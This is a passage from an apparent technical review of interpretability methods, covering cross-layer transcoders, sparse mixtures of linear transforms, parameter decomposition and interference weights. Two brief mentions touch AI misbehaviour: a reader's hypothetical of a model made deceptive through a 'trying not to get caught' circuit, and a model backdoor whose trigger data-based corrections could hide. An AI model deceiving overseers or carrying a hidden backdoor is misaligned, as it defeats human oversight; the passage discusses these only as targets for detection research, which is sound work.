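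Matching the model's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for the others. A transcoder that reproduced the small values would be modelling interference. Olah has low confidence in all these results and compares them to early experiments that a colleague might present at a lab meeting.

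### Cross-layer transcoders that skip steps

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to depart from the model's mechanism, because one of their features can write to several layers. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which appeared at the conference ICML in 2026, Georg Lange and colleagues built a small network by hand so that they would know every step. It computes

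$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP layer has four neurons and the second has one:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 (true) |
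| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 (true) |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 (false) |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 (false) |

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without activating any features in the second layer. It used eight features in the first layer. Four each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and set the matching intermediate values to zero.

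So the CLT replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table. If we erase $e$ on the first input in the table, the real second layer receives $0+0+1+0-1 = 0$ and the answer changes to false. The CLT's feature would still write "true", because it doesn't depend on $e$. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data also produced perfect outputs, but their second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

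Sparsity penalties encourage the shortcut because they increase little or not at all when an already active feature writes to more layers. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't restrict additional decoder vectors. Anthropic's penalty depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 at each of four layers has a concatenated length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features that each write one of those vectors have a total length of 4.

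The same saving lets a CLT merge a chain of identical features, such as the Copenhagen ones, into one. The loss doesn't distinguish such a chain from a computation in which a later layer turns one feature into another. Lange and colleagues suggest a causal test that blocks what the earlier layer passes to the later one. The behaviour should survive if the layers only add to the same feature and fail if the later layer depends on the earlier result.

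Readers of the study disagreed about how much a skipped step matters. One asked for inputs, such as values other than 1 and −1, on which the CLT's output differs from the network's. Georg Lange agreed that this would be a useful test but said faithfulness requires more than agreement on new inputs, since two programs might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. The reader answered that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs.

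Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute this function correctly, and asked whether the missing step mattered. Lange replied that a single-layer CLT can't be faithful because the network uses two steps, and a CLT is meant to show how the network solved the task. This reply is convincing if we want to know what happens when part of the model changes, since erasing $e$ has different effects in the two circuits. If we only want to predict outputs on these 16 inputs, the circuits are equally good.

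### Do CLTs skip steps in language models?

Shortcuts are unusually easy in the toy network because a lookup table for 16 inputs is small. A language model has too many possible inputs for a complete table, which might force a CLT to keep the intermediate steps. Lange and colleagues therefore looked for signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and they call their evidence preliminary.

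A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders were trained on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which were also trained jointly, had similar numbers in every layer. This fits the idea that early CLT features perform computation that the model performs in later layers.

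A weaker version of the pattern appears in Qwen3-8B. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, researchers at ByteDance let a CLT distribute 360 active features among 36 layers. The largest number, 14.4, went to layer 16, in the part of the model that is hardest to reconstruct. But layer 3 received 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer received only 0.9. The researchers give the same explanation, that early features can write to all later layers with little added penalty. So some computation may move to earlier layers, but it doesn't all collect in the first one.

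Lange and colleagues compared attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B, using a public cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and public per-layer transcoders. In the CLT's graphs, features in the first two layers made nearly all of the direct contribution to the top output, whereas in the per-layer graphs every layer contributed a similar amount. Different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so training differences could explain part of this gap. Early features also contribute directly when a CLT correctly merges a chain of identical features, so the result can't show how many real steps are missing from the CLT's graphs.

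The most detailed example is the prediction of "sell" in the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". With per-layer transcoders, two groups of late features combine to predict the word. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs, so the prediction seems to combine general grammar with some memorised knowledge of the licence. In the CLT's graph, the prediction looks like pure memorisation, because the features that promote "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers and the verb-list features have no counterpart.

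When the researchers pushed the verb-list features in the negative direction in the model itself, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same change produced "-ing" forms on a licence they had invented. The features were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 generated prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. This is good evidence that the model can use such a direction and that the CLT missed it, but it doesn't show how much the direction contributes when Gemma reproduces the real licence. Lange and colleagues accept that the model might use a lookup table here, in which case the CLT would be right and the per-layer transcoders would have added a step.

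They proposed several changes to CLT training but hadn't tested them. The one they thought most promising would penalise the length of each decoder vector separately, so that a feature writing to four layers is penalised about as much as four features. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen-3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed among layers. Another option would let features write only to the next few layers, which would block the longest shortcuts but also prevent a CLT from merging long chains.

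### Lookup tables and sparse mixtures of linear transforms

A transcoder can also split a single general operation into many special cases. When Anthropic traced addition, its transcoders had features for specific combinations of final digits, such as a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, whose output encoded that the answer ends in 5. There are 100 ordered pairs of final digits, so covering every pair this way takes up to 100 features.

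The model may use a more compact method. Suppose it places the ten digits around a circle, 36° apart. The digit 6 is then at 216°, and adding 9 rotates it by $9 \times 36 = 324°$ to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where the digit 5 is. One rotation for each digit added would replace the table. A rotation is a linear map whose output direction depends on its input, whereas a transcoder feature can only scale one fixed vector.

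In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a substitute whose parts are linear maps, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (MOLT):

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\; U_tV_t\,x$$

Each transform has a vector $e_t$ and a threshold $b_t$ that determine when it is active. The nonlinearity $\phi$ sets most transforms' activations to zero on any given input. The matrices $U_t$ and $V_t$ form a low-rank linear map, which acts on the input when the transform is active. Training penalises each transform's activation multiplied by the size of $U_tV_t$.

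Researchers have to choose the number of transforms and their ranks in advance. Lindsey and colleagues got their best results with a mixture of ranks. For every transform of rank 512, they used two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32.

On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, MOLTs had a much lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same L0 and number of parameters. The smallest MOLTs did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. The largest of these transcoders had about 10 million features. The transcoders' error had almost stopped improving with size, although poor tuning may explain this.

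Comparing by L0 favours MOLTs because L0 counts a rank-512 transform as one part. Ten active transcoder features can change the output in at most ten directions, while ten active transforms of even the smallest rank can change it in about 320. So the result shows that MOLTs use parameters efficiently, but not that their explanation of a particular output is shorter.

In tests on Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the Jacobians of MOLTs also had substantially higher cosine similarity to the MLP layer's Jacobian than those of transcoders with the same L0. This similarity fell as transcoders became larger, but was more stable for MOLTs. A larger transcoder can therefore have a smaller error and still respond less like the layer to small changes in its input.

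Part of the improvement follows from the higher rank of the transforms. The skip transcoders of Paulo and colleagues relax the same limit on rank with one linear map that is always active, while a MOLT has many that switch on and off. A closer match to the MLP layer's Jacobian is still an advantage, but it can't show that the transforms are the right parts, because the original layer matches its own Jacobian perfectly without explaining anything.

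Describing when a transform is active was about as easy as it was for transcoder features. One high-rank transform responds to full stops, for example, and another to Spanish text. Understanding what transforms do to their input was much harder. Lindsey and colleagues first trained SAEs before and after the layer and calculated how strongly each transform connects every pair of features. The strongest connections made little sense, presumably because many of them were interference weights.

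Labelling the edges of attribution graphs with the transforms that carried them was more successful. Some of these transforms performed interpretable computations. But many edges went through transforms that respond to common words such as "is" or "Assistant", and the role of these transforms was unclear. Other transforms seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. The addition problem that motivated MOLTs is still a reason to expect benefits from them, but they have not been shown to solve it.

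Oldfield and colleagues independently developed a similar method, Mixture of Decoders. Its transforms have full rank, which would normally require far too many parameters, so they share most of them. Column $h$ of the matrix $U_t$ is the entry-by-entry product of a vector $d_h$, which all transforms share, and a vector $c_t$, which belongs to transform $t$. Each $U_t$ is therefore the same shared matrix with its rows rescaled:

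$$U_t = \mathrm{diag}(c_t)\,D$$

With 768 output dimensions, each additional transform needs only 768 new numbers for $U_t$. *Beyond Neuron-Level Sparsity* (Chrysos, 2026) reports that the method expands a layer into thousands of such sublayers and preserves model performance much better than the alternatives, in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms have narrower roles that are easier to interpret, but they haven't compared the two methods enough to know.

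### How many parts does the model need to predict "her"?

Parameter decomposition uses the model's own weights, but it can still misrepresent how the model makes a prediction by leaving out parts that matter. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with the sentence "The princess lost her crown." Their four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They searched twice for the VPD subcomponents behind this prediction.

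The first search removed everything outside the chosen set at once and scaled each remaining subcomponent by its importance. It found six subcomponents. Four of them carry the information that "princess" is female through the first MLP layer and the last attention layer to the position of "lost". The other two are in the third MLP layer, where they respond to the verb "lost" and promote pronouns.

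The second search also required the prediction to hold when random and worst-case masks left some of the other subcomponents partly or completely in place. It kept 150 subcomponents. The table gives the probability of "her" with each set.

| Masks | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled by importance, all others removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Worst case | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

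In the first row, both sets predict "her" with much more confidence than the full model, which gives it a probability of only 0.586. A faithful account should explain why that probability isn't higher, but these sets have lost whatever makes the model assign probability to other words. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six subcomponents can produce "her" but can't suppress other mechanisms that would predict something else.

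The small set includes an attention output subcomponent that matters in the full model, where removing it changes the top prediction to "his". The set's six subcomponents also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess", although the probability falls to 0.275 under random masks. They contain the two strongest routes to the answer, but treating them as a complete circuit would be misleading.

A search using random masks alone found 14 subcomponents and missed the rest, and the probability of "her" again fell below 0.0005 in the worst case. A longer worst-case search might also find masks that lower the larger set's 0.443, since its training and the test both used searches of four steps.

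In the bracket example, where the model predicts ">" after "< u , v", testing the circuit under worst-case masks matched the full model's behavior better than testing it with everything outside the circuit removed. This is some evidence against the objection that failures under such artificial masks reveal little about the real model. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the second layer's attention output subcomponents at the position of "v" from the full model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. They then removed the same kind of subcomponents from the 158-subcomponent circuit for this prompt. The probability stayed at about 1.000 with everything outside the circuit removed, but fell to 0.021 under worst-case masks.

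A second pronoun prompt suggests that the larger circuits contain reusable parts. For "The prince lost his crown", the strict search found 160 subcomponents, and "his" had a probability of 0.383 in the worst case, compared with 0.512 in the full model. Of the 150 subcomponents for "princess", 95 reappeared at the same positions, including those that respond to "lost" but not those that carry the information "female". When the researchers ran the "princess" sentence with only the six main subcomponents for "prince", the model predicted "his". Male pronouns may therefore be the model's default, which information about a woman has to override.

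Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150 subcomponents. They believe the same problem affects any circuit search that tests only one way of removing the other parts, including much of the earlier work on circuits. Drori's pruning experiments with weight-sparse models suggest the same.

### How robust should a decomposition be?

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the same test to the whole decomposition. On 128 texts of 512 tokens, they searched for masks that would change the model's predictions as much as possible. The masks could weaken or remove only what the decomposition had marked as unneeded, with the same settings for every text.

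| Steps in the search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model were certain of the next token, a KL divergence of 0.83 would mean that the masked model gave that token a probability of 0.44. At 40.2, the probability would be practically zero. After a 20-step search, the masked model's text isn't complete nonsense, but after 320 steps, the supposedly unneeded parts can ruin its predictions. These results are for one small model.

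Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they suspect it could be much more robust. But they don't expect even a good decomposition to withstand every search, because a search can exploit the noise from inactive circuits. To withstand such searches, a decomposition would have to count all those circuits as active, which would make its explanations far too long.

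They accept that, strictly speaking, the inactive circuits do take part in the computation. Leaving them out makes the explanation much shorter but only "mostly" faithful. They suggest judging the explanation by which parts someone might actually remove to understand or edit the model, and on which texts. If those removals are unlikely to cause problems, it may not matter that removing other combinations of parts would be destructive.

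This standard is reasonable for a planned edit, because one can try the edit and measure its effects. It is harder to apply when combining explanations of single prompts into an account of the whole model. That would involve a great many combinations of parts, and nobody knows how robust a decomposition must be to support it. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their current decomposition is robust enough.

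It is also unclear whether the 320-step result reflects harmless noise or a fault in the decomposition. Although the search uses the same masks for all 128 texts, it can still adjust thousands of numbers to fit that batch. Applying those masks to new texts would help separate the two explanations. If the masks ruined the predictions on the new texts too, the fault would be systematic.

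## Which method gives fewer and more stable parts?

A faithful decomposition is of limited use if it has too many parts to examine, or if retraining gives different ones. In a direct comparison on one small language model, VPD, the latest version of parameter decomposition, needed fewer parts than transcoders for the same loss when each method had its usual training objective. But ordinary transcoders gave much more similar parts across training runs.

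### What counts as one part

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the methods on their four-layer model, which has 768 residual stream dimensions and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. A per-layer transcoder feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, or 1,536 numbers. A first-layer CLT feature has one encoder vector and four decoder vectors, or 3,840 numbers. A VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix also has 3,840 numbers, 768 in its residual stream vector and 3,072 in its neuron vector, but VPD needs subcomponents from two matrices to describe one MLP layer.

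The researchers therefore counted in three ways. To see how much the choice of count matters, suppose each transcoder has 16 active features per layer and VPD has 16 active subcomponents per matrix.

| What we count | Per-layer transcoders | CLT | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parts per layer (or per matrix for VPD) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Active parts behind one MLP output, on average | 16 | 40 | 32 |
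| Numbers in all the active parts | 98,304 | 172,032 | 491,520 |

The CLT's average is 40 because 16 features contribute to the first MLP output and 64 to the last. By the third count, VPD's description is five times as large as the per-layer transcoders' description.

These counts exclude the large network that predicts VPD's causal importances. A transcoder doesn't need such a network because it computes which features are active from the layer's input alone.

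### The comparison on one model

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the cross-entropy loss rose. For any given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder. This held for all three ways of counting parts, including counting parameters.

However, VPD had an advantage in this test. It is trained to match the model's final predictions, which determine the loss, while transcoders are normally trained to match each layer's output. The researchers therefore also trained transcoders to match the final predictions.

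When transcoders replace all the MLP layers, a later transcoder can read either the altered residual stream, which contains the errors of earlier transcoders, or the original model's clean one. The researchers trained separate transcoders for each case, and others that replaced only one layer at a time. They tested every version in all three settings. The table shows the increase in loss for VPD and some of the per-layer transcoders.

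| Trained with | Tested with altered inputs | Tested with clean inputs | Tested one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 | – |
| Clean inputs | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best | – |
| One layer at a time | 0.56–0.99 | – | 0.13–0.19 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD loses its overall lead here. With clean inputs, transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But transcoders did very badly in settings they weren't trained for. An increase of 0.42 typically lowers the probability of the correct token by about a third, while an increase of 3 lowers it by about 95%. CLTs showed the same pattern.

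Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained together on the final predictions learn to compensate for one another's errors instead of each imitating its own MLP layer. That explanation fits the results well, because a transcoder that imitated its layer accurately would work in any of the three settings.

VPD's consistency is less surprising given its training, which masks random sets of subcomponents in random sets of matrices and so creates conditions similar to all three tests. Training transcoders on a mixture of the settings might have made them more consistent too, but the researchers didn't try this.

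### Are the parts equally easy to understand?

Having fewer parts is no advantage if each one is harder to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts with an intruder test, in which a language model must pick the one text that doesn't activate a given part. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

The result depends on when a subcomponent counts as active. VPD scores much lower when any causal importance above zero counts than when only importances of at least 0.1 count. With the 0.1 threshold, it scores similarly to per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. Transcoders trained on the model's final predictions score lower than VPD.

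The threshold of 0.1 seems reasonable, because removing the subcomponents with importances below it hardly raises the model's loss. Keeping these subcomponents would also add many confusing examples.

The transcoders that matched or beat VPD on loss in the earlier comparison were trained on final predictions, and they were less interpretable. Those that matched VPD on interpretability had a higher loss, so no transcoder was clearly better than VPD on both measures on this model.

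### Feature splitting

The number of parts can also depend on how many the researchers allow. When a transcoder or SAE gets a larger dictionary, it often replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a feature for plural nouns might become three, one each for legal, medical and sports text. Only one is active at a time, so L0 doesn't rise, and each can fit its own kind of text slightly better. At the extreme, a transcoder could have a separate feature for every example in its training data.

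Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD avoids this because the parts an input doesn't need must be removable in any combination. Suppose the model has a single mechanism that outputs 1 on every plural noun. A misleading decomposition might contain three copies of it, each labeled as necessary for only one kind of text. The copies add up to three times the mechanism, so the decomposition also needs a filler equal to −2 times the mechanism. On a plural noun in legal text, the output would be as follows.

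| Parts present | Output |
|---|---|
| The legal copy alone | 1 |
| All three copies and the filler | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| The legal and medical copies | 2 |
| All three copies without the filler | 3 |
| The legal copy and the filler | −1 |

Only the first two rows give the right answer. If we give the supposedly unneeded parts random masks between 0 and 1, the output averages 1 but is typically off by about 0.7. Training with random and worst-case masks would therefore penalise this decomposition heavily.

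We could instead make each copy a third as strong, so they sum to the original mechanism without a filler. But then the model would need all three copies on every plural noun, which would triple the penalty on importance. A single part therefore has the lowest penalty.

Training enforces this rule imperfectly, so the researchers tested whether VPD splits features in practice. They trained it with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times as many available subcomponents as in their main decomposition, a range of about 19,500 to 156,000. They counted a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once per million tokens.

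All four VPD runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. But nearly all the transcoder features were live, whether the transcoder had 4,000 features or 32,000. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern for VPD or its predecessor SPD in every other model they have decomposed, including toy models and a small model trained on simple stories.

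In an earlier SPD experiment, strengthening the penalty on importance produced something like feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced this to a mathematical error involving negative causal importances.

The extra features in a larger transcoder could also be new discoveries. To check, the researchers compared parts from small and large decompositions, counting two parts as a match if their write directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the 4,000-feature per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of features had more than one match in the 32,000-feature version. In the smallest VPD run, only 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one match in the largest run.

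The 57.0% is good evidence that the transcoders split features. The 2.7% is weaker evidence that VPD doesn't, because VPD's parts often have no close match in another run. The constant number of live parts is more convincing evidence, but the parts themselves could still be different each time.

### Do the same parts come back?

Another test of stability is to train a method again with a different seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for each method, matched every part to the most similar part in the other run, and averaged the cosine similarities.

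| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| CLTs, usual training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| CLTs trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD subcomponents after grouping | 0.32 |

The value for whole subcomponents is lower because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. If both directions have a similarity of 0.5, the matrices have a similarity of 0.25. Before training, the average was about 0.13 for the directions and 0.01 for whole subcomponents, so VPD finds some of the same structure each time. But it is much less consistent than transcoders with their usual training.

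The training objective seems to explain part of this, since transcoders trained on the final predictions were no more consistent than VPD. Matching every layer's output restricts the possible solutions much more than matching only the model's predictions. VPD's parts are still less stable than those of transcoders trained to match layer outputs, which is the kind people normally use.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these results matter. They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and they consider faithfulness more important than getting the same decomposition every time. This is possible, but it weakens the claim that VPD finds the model's own mechanisms. Requiring the parts to be few, simple and removable should narrow down the infinitely many ways to split a matrix. Either these requirements still allow many different decompositions, or training doesn't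 reliably find the best one.

SAEs have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features between the two SAEs and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had cosine similarities of at least 0.7 with those of its match. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

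The overlap fell with larger dictionaries, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the same layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict fairly accurately where the feature was active. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A single SAE can therefore miss interpretable features that another run finds.

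A larger study suggests that the unstable features matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder vectors had to match. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

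Gerasimov and colleagues then compared removing stable features from the SAEs with removing four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words.

However, the unstable features together covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. For example, two SAEs might describe the same plane with different pairs of directions, one pair rotated by 45° from the other. Something similar could be true of VPD, although grouping its subcomponents raised their similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32.

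Shabalin and Piotrowski found that more than half of the features that recurred in most of their TopK transcoders closely matched single neurons.

### Tests by other researchers

VPD's developers ran the head-to-head comparison on one model with 67 million parameters. No other group appears to have repeated it as of December 2026. Cao and colleagues came closest to an independent check, with tests of VPD that also included a transcoder-style decomposition, but they developed the rival method ASPD.

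Besides the intruder test, they measured how much the parts overlap. For each pair, they divided the number of distinct tokens that both parts respond to by the number that at least one responds to. High overlap can indicate redundant parts.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test: transcoder-style | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Intruder test: VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
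| Overlap: transcoder-style | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Overlap: VPD | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

VPD did worse than the transcoder-style method in every case. Ignoring importances below 0.1 had helped a lot on the 67-million-parameter model, but it left VPD's intruder scores near chance on the two larger models. When Cao and colleagues also trained VPD to reproduce the matrix's own output, its scores rose to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24, still below the transcoder-style method's.

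These results don't contradict the original comparison, because Cao and colleagues used different models and settings and decomposed one matrix at a time. But the results cast doubt on Bushnaq and colleagues' view that parameter decomposition is "more-or-less ready" to apply at scale to models people care about.

### Mechanisms that a model uses on many tokens

VPD finds parts by looking for pieces of the weights that the model can do without on most tokens. A LessWrong reader objected that the most important circuits might not be rare. The reader suggested that a circuit for a deceptive character who is trying not to get caught might be active on about one token in 10,000 during pretraining. If later training made the model itself deceptive, the circuit could be active much more often.

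The team replied with a counterexample, the pair of subcomponents that directs attention to recent tokens. The query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduces attention to recent tokens.

Finding one such mechanism is easier than separating several. Suppose a matrix contains two rank-one circuits that the model uses independently. A correct decomposition has one part for each circuit, but a mixed one has two parts that each contain some of both, so the model needs both parts whenever it uses either circuit.

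| How often the model uses each circuit | Parts needed per token: correct | Parts needed per token: mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When circuits are rare, the correct decomposition needs half as many parts per token. When they are active 90% of the time, it needs only 9% fewer, and when they are always active, a penalty on the number of active parts gives no reason to prefer it. The last result agrees with the team's concession about circuits that are always active. The team expected that separating circuits that are frequent but not constant would lower the training loss, but didn't know whether VPD could separate them in practice.

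The objection isn't a reason to prefer transcoders or SAEs, because they also rely on each part being inactive on most tokens.

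## How much can be read from the weights without data?

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. Connections read from the weights are the same on every input, so a list of them might help us predict what a model would do on untested text. Ameisen and colleagues call interpretable parts joined by such connections the "North Star" of circuit research, and they say their own graphs fall short of it.

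For two transcoder features, the connection is their direct weight, the fixed dot product of the earlier feature's output vector $d_i$ with the later feature's input vector $e_j$:

$$V_{ij} = d_i \cdot e_j$$

For a CLT feature, $d_i$ is the sum of its decoder vectors for the layers before the later feature's layer. Direct weights leave out any influence that travels through attention or other features.

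Direct weights are easy to calculate, but it is much harder to tell which of them matter.

### Why almost every pair of features is connected

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. For vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the dot product averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that is about 0.036.

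These small overlaps add up. If 50 unrelated features are active with strength 1, their contributions to a later feature partly cancel, but the total is typically about $0.036 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 0.25$. With many features to compare, some overlaps are also large by chance. If the directions of the 24,576 features in a GPT-2 small transcoder were random, about 140 would have a direct weight larger than 0.1 in magnitude to any given later feature, and the largest would be around 0.15, so a real connection of 0.1 would be hard to pick out.

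The random estimate is a rough baseline for unrelated features, since real features aren't random directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that their overlap strengthens the signal.

As in the pentagon model, a nonlinearity can remove much of this noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features stored in one dimension. If both are rarely active, a readout that ends in a ReLU can recover nearly all the variance of each, while any linear readout leaves at least half unexplained. A direct weight is only the linear part of a readout, so it can show an overlap that the later feature's threshold removes.

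### Interference weights

An interference weight is a nonzero connection that arises from such overlap and does nothing useful in the computation. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied these weights in networks trained to imitate a known set of connections between 128 features while passing everything through 16 dimensions. The known set contained about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections. Some interference weights were as large as useful ones, so no cut-off on size could separate the two.

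In a simpler version, the researchers trained the same network twice from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in the two networks were unrelated. This suggests a way to recognise interference by comparing models, though it requires training a second model and matching its features to those of the first.

The problem also appears in full-sized transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of the features with the largest direct weights to it had no clear connection with games.

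### Correcting the weights with data

Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjusted each direct weight according to how the two features activate together on text. Their main measure, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the earlier and later features. The fraction is the earlier feature's average activation, giving more weight to tokens where the later feature is strongly active. If the two features are never active together, the result is zero.

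For example, four earlier features might connect to the same later feature as follows.

| Earlier feature | Direct weight | Average activation when the later feature is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never occurs with the later feature | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Often helps to activate it | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Is very active on nearly all text | 0.01 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Always switches it off | −2 | 0 | 0 |

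The correction removes the first connection, which is probably interference, and keeps the second. But it also ranks the third connection highest despite its tiny weight, and it misses the fourth, which is important because the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues report both problems. Even so, ranking by TWERA made many more of the game feature's connections interpretable.

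They also restricted the set of features to those active on at least ten of 10,000 addition problems, and most of the remaining direct weights made sense. For instance, the features for pairs of final digits connected to features for the matching sums. Outside such narrow areas, they found most connections between features hard to understand.

Both corrections lose some of the advantages of direct weights. Suppose a model has a backdoor, and the feature for its trigger never activates on the text used to calculate TWERA. The direct weight from that feature might reveal the backdoor, but the corrected weight is zero. In *Circuit Insights* (2025), Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues argue more generally that TWERA depends on the choice of dataset, because its values often differ greatly from the direct weights.

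### Interference in a tiny language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) measures interference in a transformer trained on real text. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a 4,096-token vocabulary. It has no layer normalisation, so the direct weights along each route are fixed products of matrices. The researchers replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's error back separately.

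They then calculated all the direct weights between tokens, positions, features and output tokens, including those that pass through attention. There were 331 million, more than 100 times the model's parameter count. Each pair has its own direct weight, but they are all calculated from the same much smaller matrices.

To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues used two measures. A weight's effectiveness estimates how much removing it would change the model's predictions. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to an output token with probability $p$,

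$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it promotes a token that other parts of the model make very unlikely. Suppose two weights each have a source that is active with strength 1 on 1% of tokens. A weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0000045. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.00105, which is over 200 times as much.

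Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight. It is positive for weights that improve predictions and negative for those that harm them. For the same kind of weight,

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln\!\big(1-p\,(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the token comes next}]\big]$$

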